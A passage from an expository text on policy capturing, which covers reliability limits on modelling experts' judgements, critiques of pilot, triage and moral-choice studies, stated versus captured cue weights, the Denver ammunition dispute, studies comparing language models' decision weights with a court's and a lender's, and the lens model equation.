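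r = Var(T) / Var(J)

A perfect model predicts T, the consistent part of the expert's judgement J. Its correlation with a new judgement is the standard deviation of T divided by that of J, which equals √r, where r is the repeat reliability. If r is 0.80, the best possible correlation is √0.80, or about 0.89. The expert's own earlier judgements correlate only 0.80 with the new ones because they also contain random variation. A model can therefore predict an expert's new judgements better than the expert's earlier judgements do.

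Squaring the limit gives the repeat reliability, which is the share of variance that a perfect model can account for. In the rheumatology study described earlier, models accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in ratings of new patients, so the doctors' reliability on those patients must have been at least about 0.88. If a held-out result is well above the limit, the likely explanations are a poor estimate of reliability or test data leaking into the fitting.

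The same thing happens with choices. Suppose an expert chooses between two options and makes her usual choice for each case 90 per cent of the time. A perfect model always predicts the usual choice, so it agrees with 90 per cent of her later decisions. When she sees a case twice, she gives the same answer if she makes her usual choice both times or departs from it both times:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

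An analyst normally has to infer the limit on a model's agreement with the expert from her 82 per cent self-agreement, and that limit depends on how her doubt is spread across the cases. If every case is equally doubtful, the limit is 90 per cent. If she is certain about 64 per cent of the cases and tosses a coin for the rest, she would still repeat herself 82 per cent of the time (0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5), but a perfect model would agree with her in only 82 per cent of cases. With two options, the limit lies between 82 and 90 per cent. Showing her a few cases many times would narrow this range.

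In the larger of two studies in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), 82 members of the public compared pairs of fictional patients and chose which one should get the only available kidney. Each participant completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, participants chose the same patient more than 99 per cent of the time for three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, but they gave their own more frequent answer only 86 to 88 per cent of the time for three controversial pairs. That is roughly the highest accuracy any model of the participants could achieve on the controversial pairs. Few of the changes were accidental, because participants were asked to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2 per cent of trials.

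Noise also helps explain why group models do so well. If three pilots have the same usual choice and each makes it 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority makes it 97 per cent of the time. *Policy Capturing to Support Pilot Decision-Making* (Marois, Lafond and colleagues, 2023) reported that models of individual pilots were about 89 per cent accurate on simulated approaches and that the group model was 100 per cent accurate. We would expect taking a majority to produce part of that gap, even if the group model contained no more information about flying than the individual ones.

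### A cockpit study with 63 decisions

Some of the highest accuracies in this literature come from very small sets of decisions. In *Integration of Policy Capturing for Online Support of Pilot Decisions*, Ramon Alaman, Marois and colleagues (2022) had four pilots each spend three hours flying unstable approaches in a flight simulator. At 1,000 feet the experimenter paused the simulation and asked whether the pilot would land or go around. If the pilot chose to land, the flight continued to 500 feet and the experimenter asked again.

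After losing the data for two decisions, the researchers had 63, which they pooled. They tested seven algorithms with leave-one-out cross-validation. The last column below converts each accuracy into a number of correct predictions:

| Algorithm | Accuracy | Equivalent out of 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 58.7% | 37.0 |
| Logistic regression | 67.3% | 42.4 |
| Neural network | 88.2% | 55.6 |
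| Random forest | 91.3% | 57.5 |
| Decision tree | 95.8% | 60.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 97.4% | 61.4 |
| Support vector classifier | 99.8% | 62.9 |

Each held-out decision is predicted either correctly or incorrectly, so 62 correct predictions out of 63 would give 98.4 per cent and 63 would give 100. The support vector classifier's 99.8 per cent therefore cannot be the share of 63 decisions predicted correctly, and neither can most of the other figures. Averaging over repeated runs could produce them, but the paper doesn't mention any.

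Always predicting "continue" would score only 57.1 per cent, because pilots continued the landing in 36 of the 63 pooled cases and went around in 27. (An earlier sentence in the paper has go-arounds in the majority, but only the later count, used here, fits the naive Bayes results.) Naive Bayes got just one more case right, and its reported precision suggests that it predicted "continue" in 62 of the 63 cases. Most of the other models did far better, so they had clearly learned something about how the pilots decided.

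It is hard to tell how much of this accuracy would carry over to new flights, because the researchers used the held-out decisions to choose each algorithm's settings, such as how closely a boundary may follow individual cases. The chosen settings may have performed best partly by luck on those decisions. Choosing the best of seven algorithms adds to the effect of luck. If seven programs guessed independently by coin toss on 63 decisions, the best would score between 58 and 59 per cent on average. Ramon Alaman and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting and call for a replication with more data. With the data they had, they could have chosen the settings by a second cross-validation within each fitting set, using the held-out decision only for the final test.

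The procedure raises two further doubts. The researchers asked pilots to fly each approach towards a preselected result, either a landing or a go-around. The models may therefore have learned to recognise which result a pilot was aiming for, which is easier than predicting a decision the pilot has not yet made. Also, if the data set included answers from the same flight at both 1,000 and 500 feet, holding out one left a near-duplicate in the fitting data.

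Disagreement among the pilots also limits how well a single model can match all four. In the study by Salvan and colleagues, pilots agreed only moderately on the same 30 cases (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though the simulator flights may have been more clear-cut. One pilot supplied 30 of the decisions and another only five, and a better test of a shared policy would have fitted the model to three pilots and predicted the fourth's decisions. The study does show that a system can collect decisions and flight data from a realistic simulator and fit models to them, which was its main purpose.

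### Asking experts to edit cases

Other studies have tried to improve prediction by getting more information from each case. *Inverse Counterfactual for AI-Assisted Decision Support* (Ramon Alaman, Lafond and colleagues, 2025) tested a technique in which people change a case until they would decide differently. Suppose a pilot would rather fly left around a storm than climb over it, because climbing burns 200 kilograms more fuel. She lowers the extra fuel until she would choose to climb. If she lowers it to 180, the analyst knows that her tipping point lies between 180 and 200, but the analyst learns very little if she lowers it to zero.

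The participants were 44 students and employees at Université Laval, not pilots. In each case they had four options: stay on course, divert to either side, or fly over the weather. They first made 130 ordinary choices. For the next 20 cases, they chose the best and second-best options, then changed one feature to make the second-best preferable. The system learned the control group's policies from all 150 ordinary choices. For the experimental group, it used the 20 edited cases in place of the last 20 ordinary ones. Everyone then judged 20 new cases.

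The system correctly predicted 71.8 per cent of first choices in the control group and 58.9 per cent in the experimental group, a significant difference in the wrong direction. But everyone had produced both ordinary choices and edited cases, so the researchers could go back and fit both kinds of model to each person. Across all 44 people, models without edited cases predicted 67.5 per cent of first choices and models with them predicted 63.6 per cent (p = 0.060). Since the groups were the same size, those averages also give the two missing figures for each group:

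| | Ordinary choices only | With edited cases |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 71.8% | 68.4% |
| Experimental group | 63.2% | 58.9% |
| Everyone | 67.5% | 63.6% |

The experimental group was about nine points harder to predict whichever method the researchers used. Only about four of the 13 points between the groups could be due to the edited cases, and chance could plausibly explain those four. The comparison within each person is better evidence than the comparison between groups, and it gives no reason to think the technique helped on average.

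Twenty test cases give only a rough estimate of how well a model predicts any one participant's judgements. If a model's true accuracy for someone is 72 per cent, its score on 20 cases will typically be about ten points too high or too low. This error alone could account for nearly all the spread between people in the control group, where the standard deviation was 11 points.

Some participants' edited cases seemed to improve prediction, and people who made smaller changes tended to gain more (the correlation between the size of the changes and the improvement was −0.34). This fits the reasoning about tipping points. But the researchers did not assign anyone to make small changes, so those who did may just have understood the task better or had clearer preferences. An experiment that limited the size of the edits for half the participants could separate these explanations. Earlier work, in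 which sonar analysts could change as many features as they liked, had already found that people struggle to invent such cases.

The paper also reports how often people's final choices matched the model's: 85.9 per cent in the control group and 72.3 per cent in the experimental group. These figures do not measure how well the model predicted choices, because whenever a person's first choice differed from the model's, the system showed its recommendation and let the person switch. This could only raise agreement or leave it unchanged. The control group accepted about half of the recommendations and the experimental group about a third. A program that picked one of the four options at random would match about 25 per cent of first choices, but it would match about 62.5 per cent of final choices if people accepted half of its recommendations.

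The model's predictions should be compared with the expert's first choices, though earlier advice may have influenced even these. An expert who has seen the system advise against several costly climbs may start avoiding them, and the model's later predictions will then look better than they should. To prevent this, the system should record its predictions and show the expert nothing until the expert has finished.

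### From written cases to live work

In triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, a model can do well on written cases without having been tested at work. Buchard, Bouvier and colleagues (2020) explain in *Learning medical triage from clinicians using Deep Q-Learning* that reliable decision trees for triage exist, but they assume that a person is there to interpret how the patient presents, so a fully automated system can't simply follow them. Learning from clinicians' decisions may get around this. Marois, Kopf and colleagues (2021) applied policy capturing to the same problem in *Evaluation of Policy Capturing to Model Judgements of Medical Experts*.

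*A Machine Learning Methodology for Identification and Triage of Heart Failure Exacerbations* describes models trained on doctors' opinions of hypothetical patients. The models performed very well on held-out cases, but those patients were hypothetical too. The researchers say they still need to compare the models with doctors triaging the same real patients, although they report having made such a comparison for chronic lung disease.

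A study of trauma care shows why that step is needed. *Validating a Vignette-Based Instrument to Study Physician Decision Making in Trauma Triage* (2014) compared the mistakes doctors made on written cases with those they made in practice. It found no correlation, either for sending too few patients to specialist care (−0.17) or for sending too many (−0.03). The P values imply a sample of a few dozen doctors at most, but a strong correlation would probably still have shown up. The written cases did distinguish between groups of doctors known to differ, so they were measuring something.

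This result contrasts with that of the rheumatologists, whose ratings of real and paper patients correlated 0.90, but the two studies measured different things. The rheumatologists rated the same patients in both forms, using the same observations. The trauma doctors met different patients in practice, under pressure and perhaps with no specialist bed available, and a doctor's error rate over a limited number of patients is noisy. The trauma result does not prove that the doctors followed a different policy at work, but because of it an analyst cannot assume that a model of written cases will predict which doctor makes which mistakes on the ward.

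An analyst can run a live test without affecting patients' care. The system makes a prediction for each patient as the information arrives and stores it where the doctor cannot see it. The analyst later compares the prediction with the doctor's judgement. The comparison should include patients for whom a cue was missing or late. Otherwise, it would cover only patients whose information was complete and on time, as in the written cases.

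Accuracy in live work can also rise or fall just because the cases are easier or harder. For Boerstler and colleagues' participants, the most a model could agree with was 99 per cent of choices on easy pairs and about 86 per cent on controversial ones. A perfect model would therefore agree with 92.5 per cent of choices if half the pairs were controversial, and with nearly 98 per cent if only a tenth were. Analysts can make live results easier to interpret by reporting accuracy on easy and hard cases separately.

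### How policies drift

An expert's policy may also change after the analyst has captured it. To detect this, the analyst needs to repeat cases within a session and between sessions. Disagreement that grows with time suggests a changing policy, because random variation alone would make people contradict themselves as often after an hour as after a year.

The longest comparison of this kind described so far is Kirwan and Currey's study of seven rheumatologists, whose repeated judgements correlated 0.76 within a session and 0.70 a year apart. Dividing 0.70 by 0.76 corrects for random variation and gives an estimate of 0.92 for the correlation between the doctors' underlying policies at the two times. A perfect model of the first session would have correlated at most 0.87 (√0.76) with new judgements made at the time and 0.80 (0.92 × 0.87) with those made a year later. This drop is modest and,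 with only seven doctors, could be due to chance.

There is more evidence over shorter periods, but it comes from members of the public. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) used the same kidney task with 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions over up to two weeks. Participants changed their answers to repeated pairs between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's 60 choices in each session. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less the two models agreed, which random variation alone would not explain. For people whose answers and models were both unstable, prediction errors were 5 to 16 per cent higher than for stable participants and increased over time.

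Some participants seem to have simplified their policies as the sessions went on, using fewer of the eight facts about each patient. Practice or boredom with the survey may explain this. A transplant doctor who has made such decisions for years, and has to defend them to colleagues, may have a much steadier policy, or one that changes abruptly when a new guideline comes out. The general-practice trainee's policy really did change, moving towards her trainer's, but she was still learning the job. There is little evidence on how experienced experts' policies drift over months, so nobody can yet say how often a model of an expert's policy needs refitting.

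Keswani and colleagues ask which version of a person's preferences a system should follow when those preferences change. For a doctor, the answer depends on why they changed. If she has started giving more weight to kidney function because of a new trial, the model should be updated to match. If she has begun skipping cues at the end of long shifts, the old model is more useful, because it can be used to show her what she is missing. The change in the weights may look the same in both cases, so someone has to ask her the reason for it.

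Refitting only to recent decisions also adds error, because the model is fitted to less data. By the formula for shrinkage, a model with ten cues fitted to the latest 100 decisions has about 11 per cent more squared error than a perfect one, while a model fitted to the last 1,000 has about 1 per cent more if the policy has stayed the same. Discarding the older 900 improves predictions only if the change in policy has added more error than the smaller sample would. An analyst can test this by having both models predict the next few months of decisions before the expert makes them.

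## Comparing captured weights with experts' own accounts and with other experts

A model that predicts an expert's judgements well may still not match her own account of how she makes them. It may also differ from models of colleagues who do the same job. An analyst who finds either difference has to work out its cause before drawing conclusions about anyone's judgement.

### Asking experts for their weights

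Analysts usually ask for *stated weights* after the last case, so that the question cannot influence the judgements. Dhami and Mumpower report that the 81 British judges in the bail study described earlier ranked the nine cues by importance after deciding all the cases. Other analysts have experts rate each cue from 0 to 100, or divide 100 points among the cues as Hoffman's two judges did. Dividing points gives the most usable answer, because a ranking can't show whether the first cue counts for twice or ten times as much as the second, and people who rate cues one at a time often put most of them near the top of the scale.

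The analyst can then compare the two sets of weights directly, or compare how well each set predicts the expert's judgements. The two comparisons can give very different impressions. Suppose a doctor divides 100 points among four cues as 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the regression on her ratings gives 70, 20, 10 and 0. She has underrated her main cue by 30 points. But if the cues are uncorrelated and vary equally, predictions from her stated weights will correlate 0.89 with predictions from the captured ones. If every pair of cues correlates 0.5, the figure rises to 0.96. Stated weights can also predict judgements badly, as the rheumatologists' did.

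The doctor in this example makes a common mistake. Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) reviewed the early research in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* and found that judges overestimate the importance of minor cues and underestimate how much they rely on a few major ones. Captured policies contain about three cues on average, according to Dhami and Mumpower, although small studies tend to miss weak cues.

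Part of the gap may come from the measure the analyst uses for comparison. In the triage example, blood pressure had 67 per cent of the summed weights but 88 per cent of the explained variance. A doctor who knew her policy perfectly could give it 67 points out of 100, but she would seem to have overrated the minor cues if the analyst compared her points with shares of variance. Stated points should be compared with shares of the summed weights. People may also give a few points to every cue just because it is listed.

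### Recognising one's own policy

In 1989 and 1992, Reilly and Doherty questioned whether people who state their weights inaccurately lack insight, since they may know their policies but be unable to put them into numbers. They showed judges a set of policies, each written as a list of cue weights, and asked them to pick out their own. Dhami and Mumpower describe the judges as quite successful and say this method indicates more insight than asking judges to state their weights.

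The significance of such a success depends on the other policies in the set. If 20 judges each chose at random from ten policies, about two would pick their own. A judge who knows only which cue she weighs most, and sees three policies that give that cue the most weight, has a one in three chance of picking hers. A stricter test would offer her policies that all share her main cue and differ in the smaller weights, which people tend to misjudge.

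*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) reports a test in which 32 British general practitioners tried to recognise their own prescribing policies among those of their colleagues. They were no better at recognising the policy they had stated than the one the researchers had captured from their decisions. We would expect them to find the stated policy more easily if their statements had expressed a firm view of how they worked.

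In a second study, the researchers recorded which information 30 general practitioners selected while making prescribing judgements. Their selections resembled their ratings of how much each item influenced them, but not the captured weights. The doctors may therefore have been reporting what they paid attention to. This would explain why people overrate minor cues, since a doctor may read ten items about every patient when only three of them usually change her decision. In *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries (1995) modelled general practitioners one at a time and likewise found that they could take only limited information into account.

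A doctor may still be right to rate a cue as important even if it rarely decides her judgement. She may refuse a drug to every patient who is allergic to it, but if few patients are allergic, the allergy will account for little of the variation in her prescribing.

### Three explanations for a gap

Psychologists have argued most about people's poor insight into their own judgements. In *Behavioral Decision Theory*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977) discuss six experiments from which Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people are unaware of what affects their judgements. Slovic and colleagues thought the criticism might be overstated, because researchers on choice had often checked people's reports against other data. The question matters in practice because, as Salerno-Ferraro, Herlihy and Evans Cameron (2026) point out in *Thinking About Thinking*, officials who decide refugee claims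 often assume that people can explain their own mental processes.

A gap between stated and captured weights cannot settle this argument by itself, because either set of weights can be inaccurate. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes a self-insight test as comparing two recovered policies, one inferred by statistics and one described by the judge.

Inconsistent judgement makes the captured weights imprecise, which alone can produce a gap between them and the weights an expert states. To estimate its size, the analyst can fit the model to two random halves of the cases and correlate the two sets of weights across the cues. If the correlation is 0.5, weights fitted to all the cases have a higher reliability of about 2 × 0.5/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67. Even if a judge stated her true weights exactly, they would then correlate with the captured weights at only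 about √0.67, or 0.82.

The cues in the model may also differ from what the judge has in mind. A doctor who says she cares most about a patient's capacity to function may mean whether he can dress himself and get to work. If the analyst measured function by grip strength, the regression could give "function" a small weight even though her account was accurate. To check, the analyst can ask her to score each patient's function before she judges severity, and use her scores as the cue. If she judges severity first, she may score function lower because she has already decided that the patient is very ill, which would inflate the cue's weight.

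If the captured weights are reproducible and the cues match the judge's own readings, poor insight is the most likely explanation for any remaining gap between those weights and the judge's account.

### What people say they want from AI answers

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared these explanations using PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. In it, 1,396 people first rated from 0 to 100 how important various attributes of an AI answer were to them, such as being factual, safe or creative. Each person then held up to seven conversations. At the start of each, up to four language models answered the same message, and the person scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis used seven of the attributes and 29,347 scored answers.

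The researchers measured twelve features of each answer's text. Seven were stand-ins for the attributes in the survey, such as the density of numbers and capitalised words for factual content. The survey had not asked about the other five, which included length, yet length had the largest weight. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.6 more points when the other features were equal. Cautionary phrases, the stand-in for safety, made almost no difference (0.05 points), although people had rated the importance of safety at 80 on average.

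People who gave an attribute higher priority did not detectably reward its stand-in more (0.09 points, with a standard error of 0.08). This may reflect poor measurement rather than poor insight, because most of the stand-ins were poor. For example, people hardly saw answers dense with numbers and names as more factual, but they did see longer answers that way. The researchers also measured each attribute by how other participants had perceived the language model that wrote the answer. When they analysed both measures together, people whose priority for an attribute was one standard deviation higher gave the perceived attribute 0.85 points more weight and the stand-in 0.00 points more. The effect disappeared when the researchers paired priorities with the wrong attributes.

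Mismatched cues therefore probably caused part of the apparent gap, but it is still unclear how much insight people had. The perceived attributes described whole language models, and when people thought a model was good at one thing, they generally thought it was good at the others too (the average correlation was 0.92). Individual participants' weights were also very unreliable. Weights from two halves of a person's conversations had an average correlation of only 0.02, and simulations gave similarly low correlations even when people really differed.

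Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, but their rankings of the seven attributes did not predict that weight. This suggests that analysts should ask experts about the cues as the model records them. For example, "Would an extra half-hour of morning stiffness raise your rating?" is a better question than "How important is stiffness?"

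### Why two experts disagree

Two experts may give different answers because they weigh the cues differently, read them differently or are inconsistent in their own judgements. They may also use different rules to combine the cues, which an analyst can treat as another difference in policy.

The analyst should first work out how much two experts would disagree because of inconsistency alone. If two doctors follow the same policy and have repeat reliabilities of r₁ and r₂, their ratings will correlate √(r₁ × r₂), which is 0.75 for reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.80. If their ratings correlate only 0.60, dividing by 0.75 gives an estimated correlation of 0.80 between their underlying policies, so the policies differ, but less than the ratings do.

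Inconsistency can keep a dispute going after its original cause has gone. In experiments that Dhami and Mumpower describe, pairs of people with conflicting policies judged a series of problems. They answered each problem separately, discussed it until they reached a joint answer, and then saw the correct one. Their policies became more alike, but they went on disagreeing because each person had also become less consistent. In the later problems, inconsistency accounted for more of the disagreement than the difference in policy did. According to Slovic and colleagues, Brehmer and Hammond compared judgement with a physical skill, in which a person can know what to do without being able to do it.

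Agreement between experts can also be misleading. Two doctors who rely on different cues will agree as long as those cues are correlated. Mumpower and Hammond called this false agreement.

Different readings of the cues can explain disagreement in a clinic, though not over paper cases. Suppose Doctor A scores a patient 4 for pain and 4 for swelling, and her policy is 6 × pain + 4 × swelling. Doctor B scores the same patient 4 and 6, and his policy is 5 × pain + 7 × swelling. The analyst can put each doctor's readings into both models:

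| | Doctor A's weights | Doctor B's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A's readings | 40 | 48 |
| Doctor B's readings | 48 | 62 |

The doctors' own ratings, 40 and 62, are 22 points apart. If they agreed on the readings, they would still differ by 8 or 14 points, depending on whose readings they used. The rest of the gap comes from their different readings. Re-examining the knee together might settle that part of the disagreement, but it would not change how much either doctor thinks swelling should count.

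*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated how 21 language models compared AI answers on individual attributes from how much weight they gave each attribute when choosing the better answer. Each model chose the better answer in 50,013 pairs and separately compared the two answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. When two models chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons. The models' fitted weights differed more, with an average correlation of 0.61 between models, although each model's own weights were highly reproducible. Seven people showed a similar pattern on 21 pairs that had divided the models, agreeing on the winner 57.6 per cent of the time and on the attributes 92.8 per cent of the time.

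Despite the high average, models that chose different winners often disagreed on some of the attributes that mattered most. They agreed only 64 per cent of the time on factual accuracy and 66 per cent on whether the final answer was correct. The researchers also left out readings that changed when the two answers swapped places, which makes agreement look higher. Different weights or rules still clearly contributed, because even when two models shared at least 20 firm attribute readings and agreed on all of them, they chose different winners 14.5 per cent of the time.

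### Grouping experts

Comparing every pair of experts is laborious when there are many, so analysts look for groups who share a policy. Bottenberg and Christal published a technique for this at Lackland in 1961, and this kind of grouping became the second stage of JAN. The analyst starts with a separate equation for each expert, then merges the two experts who can share one with the smallest loss of fit. The analyst repeats this step, merging experts or groups, until a single equation covers everyone, and then keeps the groups that existed just before the fit fell sharply.

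Suppose three perfectly consistent doctors have the same average rating and judge patients on pain and age, which are uncorrelated and vary equally. The first doctor gives pain a weight of 10 and age a weight of 0, the second gives them 9 and 1, and the third gives them 0 and 10. A separate equation for each doctor accounts for all the variance in the ratings. Using one equation for the first two doctors lowers the figure to 99.6 per cent, and using one for all three lowers it to 57 per cent, so there are two policies. Real experts are less consistent, and a clustering program will find groups even among people who differ only by chance. The analyst should therefore form the groups on half the cases and check whether the same groups appear in the other half.

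A model fitted to a large group suffers very little shrinkage but misses whatever is particular to one expert. If her departures from the group policy have a variance of D, the shrinkage formula implies that her own model predicts better once

n > σ² × (k + 1)/D

With ten cues and 36 per cent of the variance due to chance, her own model needs about 80 cases if her departures from the group account for 5 per cent of the variance, and about 400 if they account for only 1 per cent.

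PRISM participants gave only about 21 scores each. A group model ordered pairs of answers correctly 65.8 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues could improve this by at most 0.13 percentage points by adding information about the individual, whereas a more flexible group model improved it by 1.11 points. The language models studied by Cao and colleagues each judged thousands of pairs, which helps explain why their individual weights were so much more reliable.

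### The Denver ammunition dispute

People in a public dispute often argue about the facts and about what matters at the same time. Hammond and Adelman tried to separate the two in a dispute over police ammunition in Denver, and published the case in 1976. Dhami and Mumpower describe the case.

In 1974 the Denver Police Department decided to replace its round-nosed handgun bullets, arguing that they had too little *stopping effectiveness*, the ability to prevent a wounded person from firing back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which he said would flatten on impact, penetrate less and be less likely to ricochet. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups, said these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets that caused worse injuries. A bill, *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), proposed to ban them.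 The federal government was also studying police ammunition. LESL's *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition* reported on research that a standards laboratory had commissioned in 1973 into how well different bullets incapacitate people.

The public hearings concentrated on the merits of particular bullets, and policy makers ended up judging ballistics while the technical experts recommended policy. The debate did not make clear whether someone who favoured the hollow-point thought it safer for bystanders or cared more about protecting officers.

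Hammond and Adelman first established that policy makers cared about three dimensions of a bullet: stopping effectiveness, the probability of serious injury, and the danger to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each dimension, and Hammond and Adelman combined the ratings with equal weights. A bullet could do well on more than one dimension because the dimensions depend on different physical properties. The danger to bystanders is closely related to how far a bullet penetrates, and stopping effectiveness is closely related to the width of the entry wound.

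The invented ratings below show how the calculation works. Higher is better in every column, so a high score for injury means less severe injury.

| Bullet | Stopping | Injury | Bystanders | Equal weights | Weights of 60, 20 and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-nosed | 30 | 60 | 40 | 43 | 38 |
| Hollow-point | 80 | 25 | 70 | 58 | 67 |
| Another bullet | 60 | 65 | 75 | 67 | 64 |

The last bullet scores higher than the round-nosed one on every dimension, so it ranks higher whatever the weights. The last bullet's lead over the hollow-point depends on the weights, and disappears if stopping effectiveness is given 60 per cent of the weight.

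The experts rated the bullet that Hammond and Adelman recommended in Denver better than the standard one on all three dimensions. The case for replacing the standard bullet therefore didn't depend on the equal weights, which could matter only for the choice among the alternatives. The procedure was a political success, because the police department and the City Council accepted the recommendation and the police began using the bullet. Checking whether the experts' ratings were right would require comparing injuries before and after the change.

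### Objections to settling a dispute with a formula

One objection is that facts and values do not separate as neatly as the method requires. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* argues against the idea that scientific judgement can be free of values. A ballistics expert who rates the probability of serious injury has to decide what counts as serious. Mazur (1981) says in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values* that it is intrinsically difficult to show that an effect is absent. Experts who call a bullet safe for bystanders must therefore decide how much evidence is enough, which depends partly on how harmful a mistake would be. MacCoun (1998), in *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, examines how people interpret research in biased ways when the topic is politically charged. Because of this bias, the choice of experts can also become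 part of the dispute.

The choice of dimensions also limits what the dispute can cover. The three used in Denver leave out whether residents trust the police and when officers should shoot at all. A weighted sum is compensatory, so high enough stopping effectiveness can offset severe injuries in a bullet's score. Someone who believes that the police should never use outlawed ammunition would reject that trade-off whatever the bullet's total score.

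Equal weights are as much a value judgement as any others, and their effect also depends on the scales. In the table, the ratings for stopping effectiveness range over 50 points and those for bystanders over 35, so stopping effectiveness has more influence on the totals even with equal weights.

Adelman held that policy makers should be responsible for the value judgements and technical experts for the factual ones, and that a formula can then show what follows from both. This answers some of the objections if the council can change the dimensions and weights, see how the result changes, and vote against it, but the objections apply in full if the council has to accept the total.

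### Organisations and language models

An organisation that uses a language model to decide cases may want to know whether the model weighs evidence as its staff have. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, tested this by fitting the same kind of logistic regression to an organisation's past decisions and to a language model's decisions on the same cases. They compared the two sets of weights by their *cosine*, which is 1 if they are in the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposites. For example, the cosine of the weights (3, 1) and (1, 3) is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3)/(√10 × √10) = 0.6.

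Their first study used 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, half of which had found a violation. GPT-5.4-mini coded the cases on 45 yes-or-no features, such as delay and access to a lawyer. Ten language models then decided the cases. The cosine similarity between a model's weights and the Court's ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini, and did not follow price or general benchmark scores. Models that weighed the features more like the Court also reached its decision more often, with a correlation of 0.85 across all the models and sets of instructions.

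The researchers then told each model which features had been strong, moderate or weak indicators in the Court's past decisions. This raised the cosine by 0.91 for GPT-5.4-nano and by 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but barely changed it for the two GPT models that had started close to the Court. In another condition, they showed each model how its own weights had differed from the Court's and told it to correct itself. Haiku's cosine rose by 0.76, but Grok 4.1 Fast's fell by 0.35 from a starting value of 0.84.

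The Court's captured policy is only a rough standard for these comparisons. A regression on the 45 features separated violations from the other cases moderately well, with an AUC of 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The judges also knew far more about each case than the features recorded, so some of the weights may include the effects of facts the features left out.

The second study used a well-known set of 1,000 German consumer-credit files with 20 cues. Weller and Barkett compared five language models on 600 of the files, half labelled good risks and half bad. The cosines were between −0.25 and 0.06, and the models matched 44 to 54 per cent of the labels, about what guessing would achieve. Each model still followed a consistent policy of its own, since a regression on the cues could predict its decisions with an AUC above 0.90. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5 per cent of applicants good risks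 and GPT-5.4-mini 68 per cent, with similar accuracy. Telling the models the weights from the historical files raised no cosine above 0.21. After being told that it had approved too few applicants, Grok approved 99.5 per cent.

Weller and Barkett treat the labels as the lender's decisions, but other users of these files take them to record whether borrowers repaid. If those users are right, the regression shows what predicted repayment, and the low cosines mean that the models predicted it poorly. The cosines would not show whether the models weighed applications differently from loan officers.

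Telling a language model what to weigh gives only indirect control over its weights. When Cao and colleagues gave written criteria to four of their 21 models, one made more accurate choices even though its captured weights moved further from the target. They also kept each model's attribute readings, fitted new weights to the labels they wanted to match, and used the weighted sum to choose the winner. This raised average agreement with the labels on new pairs from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent, and all 21 models improved.

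In the credit study, a higher cosine would not necessarily be an improvement. The policy fitted to the historical files gave about as much weight to applicants' sex and marital status as to their housing, and only slightly less to whether they were foreign workers. Without special instructions, the language models relied less on these attributes than that policy did. The organisation therefore has to decide which parts of its old policy to keep before correcting a model towards past decisions.

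## Deciding whether the model can replace the expert

Before an organisation hands decisions over to a captured policy, it needs to know whether the model's judgements would be more accurate than the expert's. It can find this out only by comparing both with a criterion. Researchers on judgemental bootstrapping have made such comparisons since the 1960s and have usually reported that the model is more accurate.

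### When a model beats its own judge

This result is surprising, because the model uses no outcomes. The *lens model equation*, which Hammond and two colleagues published in 1964 and Tucker put into its usual form the same year, shows how it can happen:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

- r_a is achievement, the correlation between the judgements and the criterion.
- R_e is the correlation between the criterion and the weighted sum of cues that best predicts it. It measures how predictable the outcome is from the cues.
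- R_s is the linear fit of the judge, the same measure for the judgements.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums. It is high when the judge weighs the cues much as the outcome requires.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. It is above zero when the judge tends to depart from the weighted sum in the right direction, perhaps because she has noticed something that nobody recorded.

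To derive the equation, put the judgements J and the criterion Y on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and split each into a predicted part and a residual:

J = R_s × P + √(1 − R_s²) × U

Y = R_e × Q + √(1 − R_e²) × V

P and Q are the predictions of the two weighted sums, and U and V are the residuals, all rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with every cue, so U and V are uncorrelated with P and Q. Multiplying J by Y and averaging over the cases therefore leaves only two products, PQ and UV. G is the correlation between P and Q, and C is the correlation between U and V.

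If the model replaces the judge, P takes the place of J, and its correlation with the criterion is G × R_e. Subtracting the judge's achievement gives the model's gain:

Gain = G × R_e × (1 − R_s) − C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

The model is more accurate than the judge it imitates whenever G × R_e × (1 − R_s) exceeds the term containing C. The first quantity is the accuracy gained by removing the noise in the judge's answers, and the C term is the accuracy lost by leaving out whatever the judge knows beyond a weighted sum of the cues.

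The gain from replacing the expert with the model shrinks to zero as R_s approaches 1, because a model that reproduces every judgement is exactly as accurate as the expert. The model can be more accurate than she is only in cases where its prediction differs from her judgement.

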